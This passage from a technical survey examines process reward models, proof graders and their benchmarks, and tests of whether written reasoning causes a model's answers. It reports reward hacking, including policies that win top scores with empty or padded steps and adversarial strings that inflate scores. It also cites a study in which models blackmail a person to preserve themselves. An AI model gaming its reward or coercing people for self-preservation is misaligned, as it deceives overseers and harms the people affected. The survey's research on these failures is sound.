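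It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the contracts. When Bhat replaced the guided search with random sampling from the programs whose types fit together, the median program's score fell from 65.6% to 17.5%. Both versions kept the type system and the other constraints, so the comparison shows the value of guiding the search, not of checking the steps.

### Grading proofs that have no formal version

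Many proofs still have no machine-checked version. More than half of the 722 mathematics papers in an OpenAI release had no Lean code, and Xena reports that three of those have since been retracted because of a sign error. Khanna, Putterman and Song posted a faster algorithm for a classic network problem. The main ideas came from a model, and the three of them verified the argument themselves.

A proof has no final answer to compare with a key, so ordinary RLVR cannot train a policy to write one. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a trained grader instead. The grader reads a proof, writes a critique and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The grader's basic reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is an expert's score for the proof and s′ is the grader's score.

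This reward has the weakness of any outcome reward. A grader that gives a bad proof 0 earns full marks even if the error it describes does not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to read the critique and judge whether its objections are real and justify the score. The grader's reward becomes

(1 − |s′ − s|) × m

where m is the second model's rating. A correct score with an invented objection now earns little. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores remained as accurate as before. But the second model supplied these ratings as well as the reward, so the grader may partly have learned to please it.

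The policy trains on the grader's scores and must also grade its own proof. The proof's score makes up 76% of the reward, and the quality of the self-assessment makes up the other 24%. If the proof deserves a 0, the policy can still earn up to 0.24 by describing the flaw accurately, but it earns nothing if it says the proof is complete.

With heavy sampling, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. It kept revising until a proof passed all 64 of its gradings or it reached a limit on the number of rounds. Because one grader's errors tend to repeat, 64 passes from it are weaker evidence than 64 independent passes would be.

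## How reliable are process reward models when tested?

Most reasoning traces cannot be checked exactly, so a trained or prompted model has to judge them. Its accuracy depends on the traces' source and subject, and on whether a policy has been trained on its scores.

### Finding the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test. It contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad level (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and annotators with doctoral-level training marked the earliest wrong step, if any, in each. A verifier has to identify that step or report that there is none. For the baker's trace, the correct answer is line 1, and the verifier's judgments of lines 2 and 3 aren't scored.

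The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the verifier's accuracy on faulty traces, a, and its accuracy on sound ones, b:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A verifier that locates the first error in 60% of faulty traces and accepts 90% of sound ones has an F1 of 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.72, or 72 out of 100, compared with a plain average of 75. The gap is much larger when the two accuracies are far apart. A verifier that accepts every trace is right about all the sound ones and none of the faulty ones, so its average is 50 but its F1 is 0.

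A solution entered the benchmark only if three of at most five annotators agreed on it. Even among the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three annotators all agreed on only 47.8%. The excluded solutions probably include many of the hardest to judge, so verifiers would likely do worse on unfiltered solutions.

In the first tests, PRMs did poorly. Math-Shepherd scored 31.5. Skywork-PRM-7B, the best PRM that other groups had released, scored 42.1, and its F1 fell from 70.8 on GSM8K to 21.0 on Omni-MATH. A PRM that Zheng, Zhang and colleagues trained on PRM800K reached 56.5. General models prompted to find the first error often did better. GPT-4o scored 61.9, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9. PRMs have since caught up on this benchmark. The small critic that Fan and colleagues trained with TIPS reached 85.2.

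A single F1 score doesn't show which kinds of error a verifier misses. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) therefore built *PRMBench* by having GPT-4o introduce specific faults into correct PRM800K solutions. It has 6,216 test cases in nine categories, with a label on every step. The faults include contradictions, missing conditions, theorems that hold only in another setting, and confidently stated falsehoods. In two categories, the only faults are redundant or circular steps, and another category contains alternative correct solutions that a verifier should accept.

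The benchmark's PRMScore is a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct ones. For wrong steps, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged steps that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong steps that are flagged). People scored 83.8, and random guessing scores 50. The best models were o1-mini and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0, both at 68.8, just ahead of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B at 68.2. The Qwen PRM scored 78.6 on confident falsehoods but only 50.4 on redundant steps. The low score on redundant steps is not clearly a defect, because a redundant step is still valid and a PRM that judges only validity should accept it.

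Both benchmarks use traces from models released in 2024 or earlier. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems, most of them open-ended, without a short answer to check. Experts spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps. A step fails if it rests on an earlier mistake or cites a result without justifying its use. Line 2 of the baker's trace would fail here, although the checker behind FoVer's labels would pass such a step. Verifiers have to label every step, judge the whole solution and locate the first error. The scoring formula is the same as in ProcessBench.

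| Verifier | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Hard2Verify, first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 68.2 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 65.5 | 32.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 65.1 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 58.0 | – | 2.5 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 87.9 | 68.8 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | – | – | 60.6 |
| GPT-5, prompted | – | – | 69.7 |

The larger Qwen PRM loses more than half of its ProcessBench score on harder problems with solutions written by stronger models. Pandit and colleagues describe scores below 50 as worse than random guessing, which is true for a yes-or-no verdict but not for locating an error. Flipping a coin to decide whether a nine-step solution contains an error, and then picking a step at random, would score about 10. By that standard, the Qwen PRMs do find some errors, but Skywork-PRM-7B does no better than guessing.

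Weak verifiers fail mainly by accepting nearly every step. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about a polynomial but proved it for only one input. The open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the gap. Song and colleagues found the same pattern on simpler problems, where ReasonEval-7B correctly judged 95.5% of the correct steps but only 21.2% of the wrong ones.

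Prompted critics improve when they reason for longer. GPT-OSS-120B's score for labelling every step rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller GPT-OSS-20B barely helped, so the extra computation has to go into examining the steps. GPT-5 also located the first error more often when asked to label every step than when asked only to name the faulty one (75.7 against 69.7). These critics date from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

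A model may be worse at catching errors in its own work, but the evidence here is mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught fewer errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. But Gemini's errors were also the hardest for GPT-5 to catch, so they may have been more subtle.

PRMBench also supports the earlier finding that PRMs good at spotting errors are not necessarily good at choosing answers. Across seven PRMs, Song and colleagues found almost no relation between PRMScore and accuracy in choosing among eight solutions (a rank correlation of −0.05). Math-Shepherd scored below chance on PRMBench but was slightly more accurate at choosing solutions than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (74.3% against 73.4%). But all seven PRMs scored between 72.7% and 75.1% at choosing solutions, so their order may be mostly noise.

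### Other subjects

PRMs retain some ability to judge steps on new material. Lightman and colleagues' PRM kept its lead on exams too recent for its base model to have seen, and Khalifa and colleagues' ThinkPRM also did well on programming problems. As in competition mathematics, each step in exam questions and short programs follows from information on the page.

In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) studied biological protocols, which are ordered instructions for an experiment. A step can be sensible on its own and still fail because no earlier step produced the material or condition it needs. The verifier has to judge the protocol before anyone knows how the experiment turns out. It also can't treat every departure from a published protocol as an error, since there may be several good ways to run the experiment.

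The test set has 2,649 protocols with 11,701 steps. The table gives precision, recall and ordinary F1 for finding wrong steps. Med-PRM is a PRM for medicine, VersaPRM is one for several academic subjects, and BioPRM is the verifier that Shao, Ling and colleagues trained for this task.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-PRM | 9.7% | 2.9% | 4.5 |
| Med-PRM, adapted to the task | 19.9% | 38.1% | 26.2 |
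| VersaPRM | 32.5% | 51.0% | 39.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 35.7% | 55.6% | 43.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41.3% | 56.6% | 47.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 67.2% | 50.6% | 57.7 |
| BioPRM | 85.0% | 70.3% | 76.9 |

Even a PRM for medicine, a neighbouring subject, was almost useless without adaptation, and three general models from 2026 did better than both PRMs borrowed from other subjects. BioPRM led with only 8 billion parameters, so training on the right subject seems to matter more than size. Its lead may be exaggerated, because language models helped construct the errors in both the training and the test protocols. BioPRM may partly have learned to recognise inserted errors, and it could do worse on mistakes that arise naturally when a model or a scientist writes a protocol.

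The study also shows why one can't compare F1 scores across benchmarks without knowing the formula. When judging whole protocols, the adapted Med-PRM got an F1 of 66.0 by flagging nearly every protocol, including 99.8% of the sound ones. ProcessBench's formula would have given it a score below 1.

### Traces by reasoning models

PRMs have mostly learned from tidy solutions, but reasoning models often revise their work as they go, so their writing can differ from a PRM's training data even when the subject is the same. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested PRMs with seven language models. The PRMs improved the results of mathematical models that write ordinary solutions, but they did not improve those of reasoning models and sometimes made them worse.

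Dontsov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM to find out what a PRM responds to. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable pattern. Of the reasoning features they analysed, 80% responded to formatting, such as whitespace, punctuation and unusual characters, rather than mathematical content.

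This count doesn't show how much each feature affects the score, and the remaining 20% could account for most of the score. Another possible explanation is that a PRM learns little about traces that go wrong and then recover when its training labels stop at the first error, as most of PRM800K's do. Either way, good results on ordinary solutions are weak evidence that a PRM will be reliable on the long traces that current models write.

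### Changing a trace to see what the score depends on

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, edited ProcessBench traces and measured how two PRMs' scores changed. Some edits left the reasoning intact, so the score should stay the same. Others broke the reasoning or its connection to the question, so the score should fall sharply. These are average changes on a scale from 0 to 1:

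| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Wordier phrasing | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption in a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| A different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| No question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs ignored changes of wording, which is an improvement on older reward models that favoured long answers. Their response to broken logic was uneven. The Qwen PRM reacted strongly to changed numbers and to most of the unfounded assumptions, but it often accepted a solution to an entirely different question. Skywork's average reaction was weaker for every edit except removing the question. (The paper's text describes Skywork as the PRM that reliably catches a mismatched question, but the averages in its appendix point the other way.)

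Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency rather than verify reasoning. This is too strong for the Qwen PRM, since a pure fluency detector would not lower its score by 0.85 when only the numbers in the question change. The results fit the weaker claim that each PRM has learned to check some parts of the reasoning but leaves large parts unchecked.

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, looked for harmless edits that raise a score. They added steps that restate earlier ones, swapped steps that don't depend on each other, or inserted words such as "clearly". None of these edits changes the final answer. Using 4,687 traces, about half of which they had deliberately corrupted beforehand, they counted how often the score rose by more than 10%:

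| PRM | Restatements | Reordering | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

RLHFlow-PRM looks robust only because its scores barely correlated with correctness to begin with (0.10). The other four PRMs have different weaknesses, so a test designed around one PRM's failures may miss another's.

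Restatements work by simple arithmetic. Shihab and colleagues scored each trace by the mean of its step scores. If a trace has k steps with mean score r, and someone adds m restatements with mean score s, the trace's score changes by

m / (k + m) × (s − r)

If four steps average 0.6, adding two restatements that each score 0.9 raises the mean to 0.7. Such filler raises the mean most when the original steps score low. The Qwen PRM's high figure is partly due to averaging the step scores, because adding a step cannot by itself raise their minimum or product.

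Reordering did the most damage to Math-Shepherd, where the correlation between score and correctness fell from 0.38 to 0.23. Shihab and colleagues attribute this to random noise in the scores. By their own formula, noise alone would cause such a drop only if its variance were about 1.8 times that of the original scores. Their plots suggest that the wrong traces' scores rose while the correct traces' scores stayed roughly the same, which would be more worrying. Some score changes may have been justified, since annotators who checked a sample found that 11.3% of the reorderings had damaged the reasoning. The study excluded these cases, but the annotators checked only 500 edited traces in all.

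A prompted Llama-3-8B critic was much steadier. Its correlation with correctness was 0.34 before the edits, lower than most of the PRMs', but none of the three edits reduced it by more than 0.014.

### Training a policy on the score

Training a policy on a PRM's scores tests the PRM harder than a fixed benchmark does. Another model wrote the benchmark's traces, so a rare flaw in the PRM barely affects the result. Training makes high-scoring traces more common, including those that don't deserve their scores. If one trace in 1,000 gets an undeserved top score, as in the earlier best-of-N example, the flaw lowers the benchmark result by a tenth of a percentage point. But if each round of training doubles the odds of such a trace, such traces make up about half of the policy's output after ten rounds.

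Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems with a PRM's score as the only reward. The policies reached PRM scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. The two PRMs led to quite different failures. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%, as the policy learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions.

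With the Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had stopped attempting the problems and wrote only a sentence saying it would solve them step by step. A PRM trained to detect mistakes has nothing to penalise in such a sentence. Tiwari and colleagues scored each trace by its lowest-scoring step, but this does not prevent the problem when the whole trace is one harmless sentence.

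They then reworded the solutions of the Skywork-trained policy without changing the mathematics. On AIME 2025 problems, the PRM's average score had been 0.246 for the untrained policy and 0.641 for the trained one, but it fell to 0.472 for the reworded solutions. By this measure, style accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The remaining 57% is not evidence of better reasoning, since accuracy hardly moved. In the earlier test, rephrasing ordinary benchmark traces changed this family's scores by a few hundredths at most, so training led the policy to traces whose scores depend much more on wording.

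A PRM that resists one kind of pressure may not resist another. Tiwari and colleagues separately used an automated search to find short strings of text that raise a PRM's score for flawed solutions. On new problems, the best string raised the small Skywork PRM's average score from 0.31 to 0.92. The same method raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score by at most 0.07. It did not work on the Qwen PRM, even though that was the PRM that a policy drove to a perfect score almost immediately. The search used only eight solutions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

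AIME is arguably far too hard for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. If the policy almost never solves a problem, it has few sound solutions to reinforce, and exploiting the PRM may be the only way for it to gain reward. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, because their policy, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, could already solve about half of the problems in their MATH validation set. They trained it without known answers, using three PRMs as the source of reward in separate runs. With ReasonFlux-PRM-1.5B, accuracy fell from 52.8% to 2.2%. With the 7-billion-parameter version, it fell from about the same level to zero. With PURE-PRM-7B, it rose from 53.1% to 55.2% after 20 steps, then fell to zero by about step 40.

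Cheng and colleagues, who developed PURE-PRM-7B, found that training on its scores alone, with their minimum-based method, roughly matched training on outcome rewards. So the PRM alone doesn't determine whether training collapses. The starting policy, the problems and how step scores are converted into rewards probably all matter, and there is no reliable way to tell in advance which combinations are safe.

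Collapse can also happen with rewards that don't come from a PRM. Ye and colleagues also rewarded traces whose answer matched the majority of the policy's own answers. The policy ended up giving 1 as its answer to nearly every question. Its average reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00, close to the maximum, while its accuracy on the training problems fell from 44% to 2.4%.

### Defences and their limits

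One response is to detect suspicious traces before they earn a reward. Shihab and colleagues tried three simple detectors on Math-Shepherd. The table gives the share of altered traces that each detector flagged and its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random altered trace as more suspicious than a random unaltered one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Detector | Restatements flagged | Reorderings flagged | AUROC |
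|---|---|---|---|
| Lower of the PRM's and a critic's scores | 19% | 34% | 0.72 |
| Penalty for length | 13% | 22% | 0.63 |
| Comparison with the range of honest scores | 0% | 0% | 0.53 |

The first two also flagged 4–6% of honest traces. The third flagged nothing because the edits kept scores within the normal range, moving some wrong traces to scores that good traces often get. In practice, the first two would probably be even less useful than the table suggests, because they flag a trace that scores much higher than its original version, and a trace that a policy pads from the start has no original.

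Adversarial training would instead add a PRM's known failures to its training data, with correct labels. Tiwari and colleagues recommend it but did not test it. The closest tested method is probably that of Lightman and colleagues, who retrained their PRM on convincing solutions with wrong answers, but they never trained a policy on the resulting scores. A PRM trained this way learns only about the failures someone has found. Since each PRM has its own weaknesses, and a policy keeps producing new kinds of text, a fixed set of adversarial examples will become outdated. PRIME avoids this by updating its PRM throughout training, but it needs known answers for those updates.

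Ye and colleagues kept the imperfect reward but changed the training rule. The group's agreement on an answer still determines the reward, but training does not directly adjust the probabilities of the answer's own tokens, so the policy can gain more reward only by changing the reasoning that leads to the answer. This prevented collapse with all three models they tested, and the average result over nine benchmarks came within 0.7 points of training with known answers. With a quarter of the usual adjustment to the answer tokens, training remained stable, but with half it slowly deteriorated and with three quarters it collapsed. The method targets a shortcut in which the policy gains reward by directly making the answer's tokens more likely, so there is little reason to expect it to stop a policy from writing empty or ornate steps to raise its PRM score. Ye and colleagues tested it only with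 rewards based on agreement.

The best-supported defence is to keep some reward for correct answers, as Cheng and colleagues and Agrawal and colleagues did in their most successful runs. Palandye and colleagues saw a similar benefit without a PRM. When they rewarded only steps, their small model often contradicted itself, probably because its traces had become so long. It made more derivation and arithmetic errors when they rewarded only answers. Rewarding both led to fewer severe errors of both kinds, although the sample was small and GPT-4o classified the errors.

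An answer check would have given no reward to the policy that only said it would solve the problem. But it would still reward a solution with flawed steps if the final answer was correct. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues found flawed steps in only 3.5% of the correctly answered GSM8K problems, but in more than half of those from Omni-MATH. Answer checks are also unavailable for open-ended proofs and laboratory protocols, where people most need a verifier that can judge the steps.

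## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A trace can pass every step check and still have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model is already most likely to answer 3 after reading the baker's problem, perhaps because its training data contained many similar ones. It can still write three correct lines that end in 3, and a verifier will rightly accept them even though the model would have answered 3 without them.

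The question is a confounder because the model generates the trace from the question and the answer from both, so the trace and answer can agree even if the trace has no effect on the answer. To test for an effect, researchers keep the question fixed, change the trace, and compare P(answer | question, do(trace)) across versions. Anyone who can run the model can do this, but the results are often hard to interpret.

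### Cutting, swapping and corrupting a trace

The simplest test is to cut the reasoning trace short and make the model answer immediately. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) dates such tests to 2023, when researchers truncated, corrupted and paraphrased traces and found that models could still reach correct answers. According to *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), steps stop helping about 85% of the way through a typical GSM8K trace. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning kept their performance when researchers removed all the reasoning.

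A model might also use the trace only for extra computation, regardless of its wording. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) tested this by replacing each trace with one of similar length that the model had written for another question. The original answer became less probable in every model, so the words do affect the answer. But this doesn't show that the models needed the original trace, because a trace about the wrong problem could mislead a model that would have reached the same answer without any trace.

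Another approach is to damage one step and let the model continue. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this on nine open models with problems that all nine could solve. They edited each trace at five points. The edits included adding a wrong step or a false fact, inserting random characters, and replacing a step with a Wikipedia paragraph. The model then continued eight times from each edit. In most settings, a majority of the continuations reached the correct answer on nearly every problem.

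The edits affected how the models reasoned afterward. Normally, about 15% of their sentences expressed doubt. This share jumped after an edit, then returned to normal within about five sentences. The Wikipedia text made the rest of the trace more than three times as long on average. Paraphrasing the trace so far, which kept its content but removed much of the hedging, lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit.

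Some of the steps planted as errors may have been correct. In one example problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number 12 less than nine times the original. The "wrong" step that von Recum and colleagues show for this problem correctly restates that condition.

### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, ask whether RLVR makes models rely on their traces. Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), uses truncation. For a trace of T tokens, let pₖ be the probability of the model's answer if it has to answer after the first k tokens, and p_T the probability after the whole trace. Then

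CIR = (1/T) × Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where the sum runs over every k from 1 to T. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a yes-or-no variable with probability pₖ and one with probability p_T. It is 0 if the two probabilities are equal and, in bits, 1 if one is 0 and the other is 1. If the model is as sure of its answer at the start of the trace as at the end, CIR is 0.

CIR also depends on how early in the trace the model reaches its answer. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.05 until the model writes a decisive calculation, and 0.95 from then on. JS is 0.71 before the calculation and 0 after it. If the calculation comes halfway through the trace, CIR is 0.36. If it comes a fifth of the way through and the model spends the rest checking it, CIR is only 0.14, although the answer depends on the calculation just as much.

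The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), asks whether the trace leads to an answer without help from the question. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues delete the stated answer from the trace, which leaves t′, and ask another model (GPT-4o-mini) to follow t′ to an answer, once with the question q and once without it:

SR = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), otherwise 0

Here ŷ is the answer the other model gives. This measures whether the trace is complete enough to follow, not whether it is valid. The baker's flawed trace would probably count as sufficient, since anyone who follows its three lines gets 3.

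### Results on 40 tasks

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with answer rewards on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles such as rotating a matrix or filling in a small sudoku. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, and tasks that started with low values rarely recovered. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle ended by writing "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions, instead of a trace.

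Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found the best evidence that these traces were dispensable by training the same model on the same tasks to answer directly, a comparison that involves no editing. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason was on average 5.3 points less accurate than the one trained to answer directly. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. Low scores therefore mostly occurred on tasks that the model could learn without writing out its reasoning.

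That also suggests that the decline is not universal, and on the hardest MATH problems the same training had the opposite effect:

| | CIR | SR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 0.23 | 0.23 | 11% |
| After RLVR | 0.51 | 0.42 | 56% |

However, the experiment's example of an improved trace is wrong. The problem is to find the area between y = |x| and y = 3 − |x|, which is a square with diagonals of length 3 and an area of 4.5. The trace describes a triangle with base 6 and height 1.5, which also has an area of 4.5. So a model can learn to rely more on its reasoning without the reasoning being valid.

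### Two remedies

One remedy is to fine-tune the model on good reasoning traces before RLVR. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues did this for eight tasks where CIR and SR had ended near zero, using traces by o3-mini with the final answers removed. With 64 traces, CIR after RLVR was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without them, and SR was about 0.65, compared with below 0.1. With 512 traces, SR reached about 0.75. Final accuracy also tended to increase with the number of traces, from about 30% with none to between 50% and 63%.

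The other remedy needs no expert traces and adds one of the measures to the reward:

r = r_answer + α × SR, or r = r_answer + β × CIR

Rewarding either measure generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same. A policy could raise SR by repeating the question in its trace, so the researchers also computed a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and it improved as well.

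These rewards don't make the steps correct either. In one trace, a model trained on the SR reward calculates that two ways of rearranging a string each take 10 swaps, then concludes that the minimum is −1 because both take the same number. A policy might also raise CIR just by delaying the decisive step, which would make the trace longer without making it more useful.

### Does RLVR strengthen the trace or weaken it?

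Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, reach a much more favourable conclusion about RLVR. They replaced traces with random reasoning and, separately, added a misleading hint to the question, such as "I think the answer is w", where w is wrong. They report each effect as a share of the largest possible drop in accuracy. Depending on which effects are statistically significant, they assign each combination of model and task to one of four causal structures:

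| Structure | Random trace lowers accuracy | Misleading hint lowers accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain (the ideal) | Yes | No |
| Common cause | No | Yes |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes |
| Isolation | No | No |

QwQ-32B, trained mainly with RLVR, and DeepSeek-R1, trained with RLVR and other methods, each showed the ideal structure on five of six tasks. Three models distilled from R1 showed it on half of their tasks, and five ordinary language models showed it on an average of 30% of theirs.

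A model can have an ideal structure even if the trace does not determine most of its answers. For R1, Fu and colleagues distinguish the long thinking text from the shorter explanation that follows it. Randomizing the explanation lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 96.2% to 85.8%, which was enough to count as a causal chain. Randomizing the thinking while keeping the explanation had no significant effect on any task. The thinking could still affect the answer by shaping the explanation, which this test cannot detect.

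They also ran RLVR themselves on two versions of Qwen2.5-3B. These are averages over six tasks, before and after 2,000 training steps:

| Starting model | Effect of random trace | Effect of hint | Ideal structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 61.2% → 58.7% | 7.5% → 5.5% | 1 → 4 |
| Base | 41.2% → 64.9% | 56.0% → 15.4% | 0 → 2 |

For the instruction-tuned model, the trace had a significant effect on all six tasks both before and after training, and its average effect fell slightly. The three additional ideal structures appeared only because the hint stopped having a significant effect. This shows that the model became harder to mislead, but it doesn't show that the model relied more on its trace. The base model's results do support the claim that RLVR strengthens the trace's effect, although much of the increase came from addition, where the effect rose from 5% to 98%.

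Model size cannot explain the whole disagreement, since both studies trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B. The tasks differ more. Fu and colleagues trained on mathematics problems, where written intermediate results help, and the MATH result of Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues also suggests this. Many ReasoningGym puzzles, however, could be learned without written intermediate results.

The measures also capture different things. A model might answer correctly 95% of the time with no trace, 95% with its own trace and 35% with a random one. Its CIR would be close to zero because it does not need the trace. The random trace would still remove 63% of its accuracy, which Fu and colleagues would count as a strong causal effect. Both results would be correct, because a bad trace can mislead a model even if it can answer without one.

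Other evidence gives some reason to doubt that the written reasoning produces the answer. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted plausible but flawed reasoning into the traces of twelve open models. They call a model faithful on a problem if its reasoning and answer agree both with and without the insertion, and if the insertion changes either the reasoning's conclusion or the answer. By this standard, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful, mostly because reasoning and answer disagreed. Comparisons within model families suggested that adding RLVR-style training after supervised fine-tuning can lower faithfulness, by 10–14 points according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026).

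Part of that drop could be an artefact. A model that spots the planted flaw, explains it and returns to its original answer is unfaithful by Han and colleagues' formula, because neither conclusion has changed. RLVR might make models better at recovering from flaws in this way. Faithfulness was lowest in mathematics and code, where errors are easiest to spot.

These studies suggest that RLVR makes a model's answers depend more on the trace mainly when the model cannot solve the task without it. Most of the training experiments used models with about 3 billion parameters. A much larger model can solve more problems without a trace, so it may need one only for much harder problems.

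### Necessary and sufficient steps

A trace that matters as a whole may still contain steps that do not. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) found that only a small subset of steps had a causal influence on the answer. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, try to identify such steps using definitions from Judea Pearl's theory of causation:

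- A trace is sufficient to the extent that it would turn a wrong answer into a correct one if it replaced the trace that led there.
- A step is necessary to the extent that a correct answer would become wrong if someone corrupted the step and the model rewrote everything after it.

The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the probability that the answer is correct with the original trace and wrong with the altered one. Like the question about the severe patients who took the drug, this concerns two outcomes for a single case, and in general the two separate success rates don't determine it. But if the original trace always leads to the correct answer, the ambiguity disappears:

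PNS = 1 − P(correct | do(altered trace))

Sampling rewritten traces gives an estimate of a step's probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). If 8 of 10 rewritten traces still reach the correct answer, the step has a PNS of about 0.2. The method goes through the trace in order and drops every step whose PNS is below a chosen threshold. With Qwen-2.5-72B, this shortened GSM8K traces from 8.1 steps to 2.0 on average, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. On the much harder AIME problems, it removed almost nothing (12.5 steps to 12.3).

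The pruning procedure has access to the correct answer, so the higher accuracy is not evidence that a model would do better by itself. Fine-tuning is a fairer test. After training on 1,229 pruned traces, a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation used 33 steps per MATH-500 problem instead of 77, and its accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.2%. After training on the same traces without pruning, it used 55 steps and reached 81.6%, so pruning reduced the accuracy gain. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, however, reached 86.7% accuracy with pruned traces and 59.8% with unpruned ones.

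Whether a step is necessary depends on the model doing the reasoning as well as on the step itself. The models that von Recum and colleagues tested recovered from nearly every edit to their reasoning traces, so almost any single step would look unnecessary. Yu, Wang and colleagues try to limit this problem by requiring rewritten steps to differ in meaning from the originals.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measured how persistently a step's content comes back after it is removed. They resampled the trace until the content stayed absent before measuring the effect on the outcome. They used a scenario in which models threaten to expose a person's affair, apparently to preserve themselves. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were easy to remove, and removing them hardly changed how often the models blackmailed the person.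 Sentences that planned the threat were harder to remove and had more effect. A reader of the trace could easily have mistaken the stated motive for the cause.

### When the test changes the result

All these tests assume that a model treats an edited trace as it would treat its own. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found in *Schrödinger's CoT* that this assumption can be false. They had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in steps, such as 111 + 400 = 511 and 511 + 30 = 541, and changed a digit in one step. If the next number depended on that step, it should have changed to match, but on average it did so only 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the sum from the previous line, it wrote the original sum about half the time.

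When the model could continue freely, it openly corrected the error in 73.3% of the 60 traces the researchers read. In another 13.3%, it reasoned with the wrong number but still gave the correct answer. In 10%, it changed the calculation to make the wrong number fit, such as by rewriting 252 + 175 as 252 + 500 − 325.

This could mean that the model never relied much on the steps. To test that, Kang and colleagues recorded the model's attention patterns, which determine how strongly it draws on each earlier token, from traces without errors. They then forced the model to use those patterns while reading an edited trace. For the step they tested, the model followed the edit 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when it could adjust its attention. With patterns recorded from other edited traces, it followed the edit only 14.7% of the time, so freezing attention does not by itself explain the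 increase.

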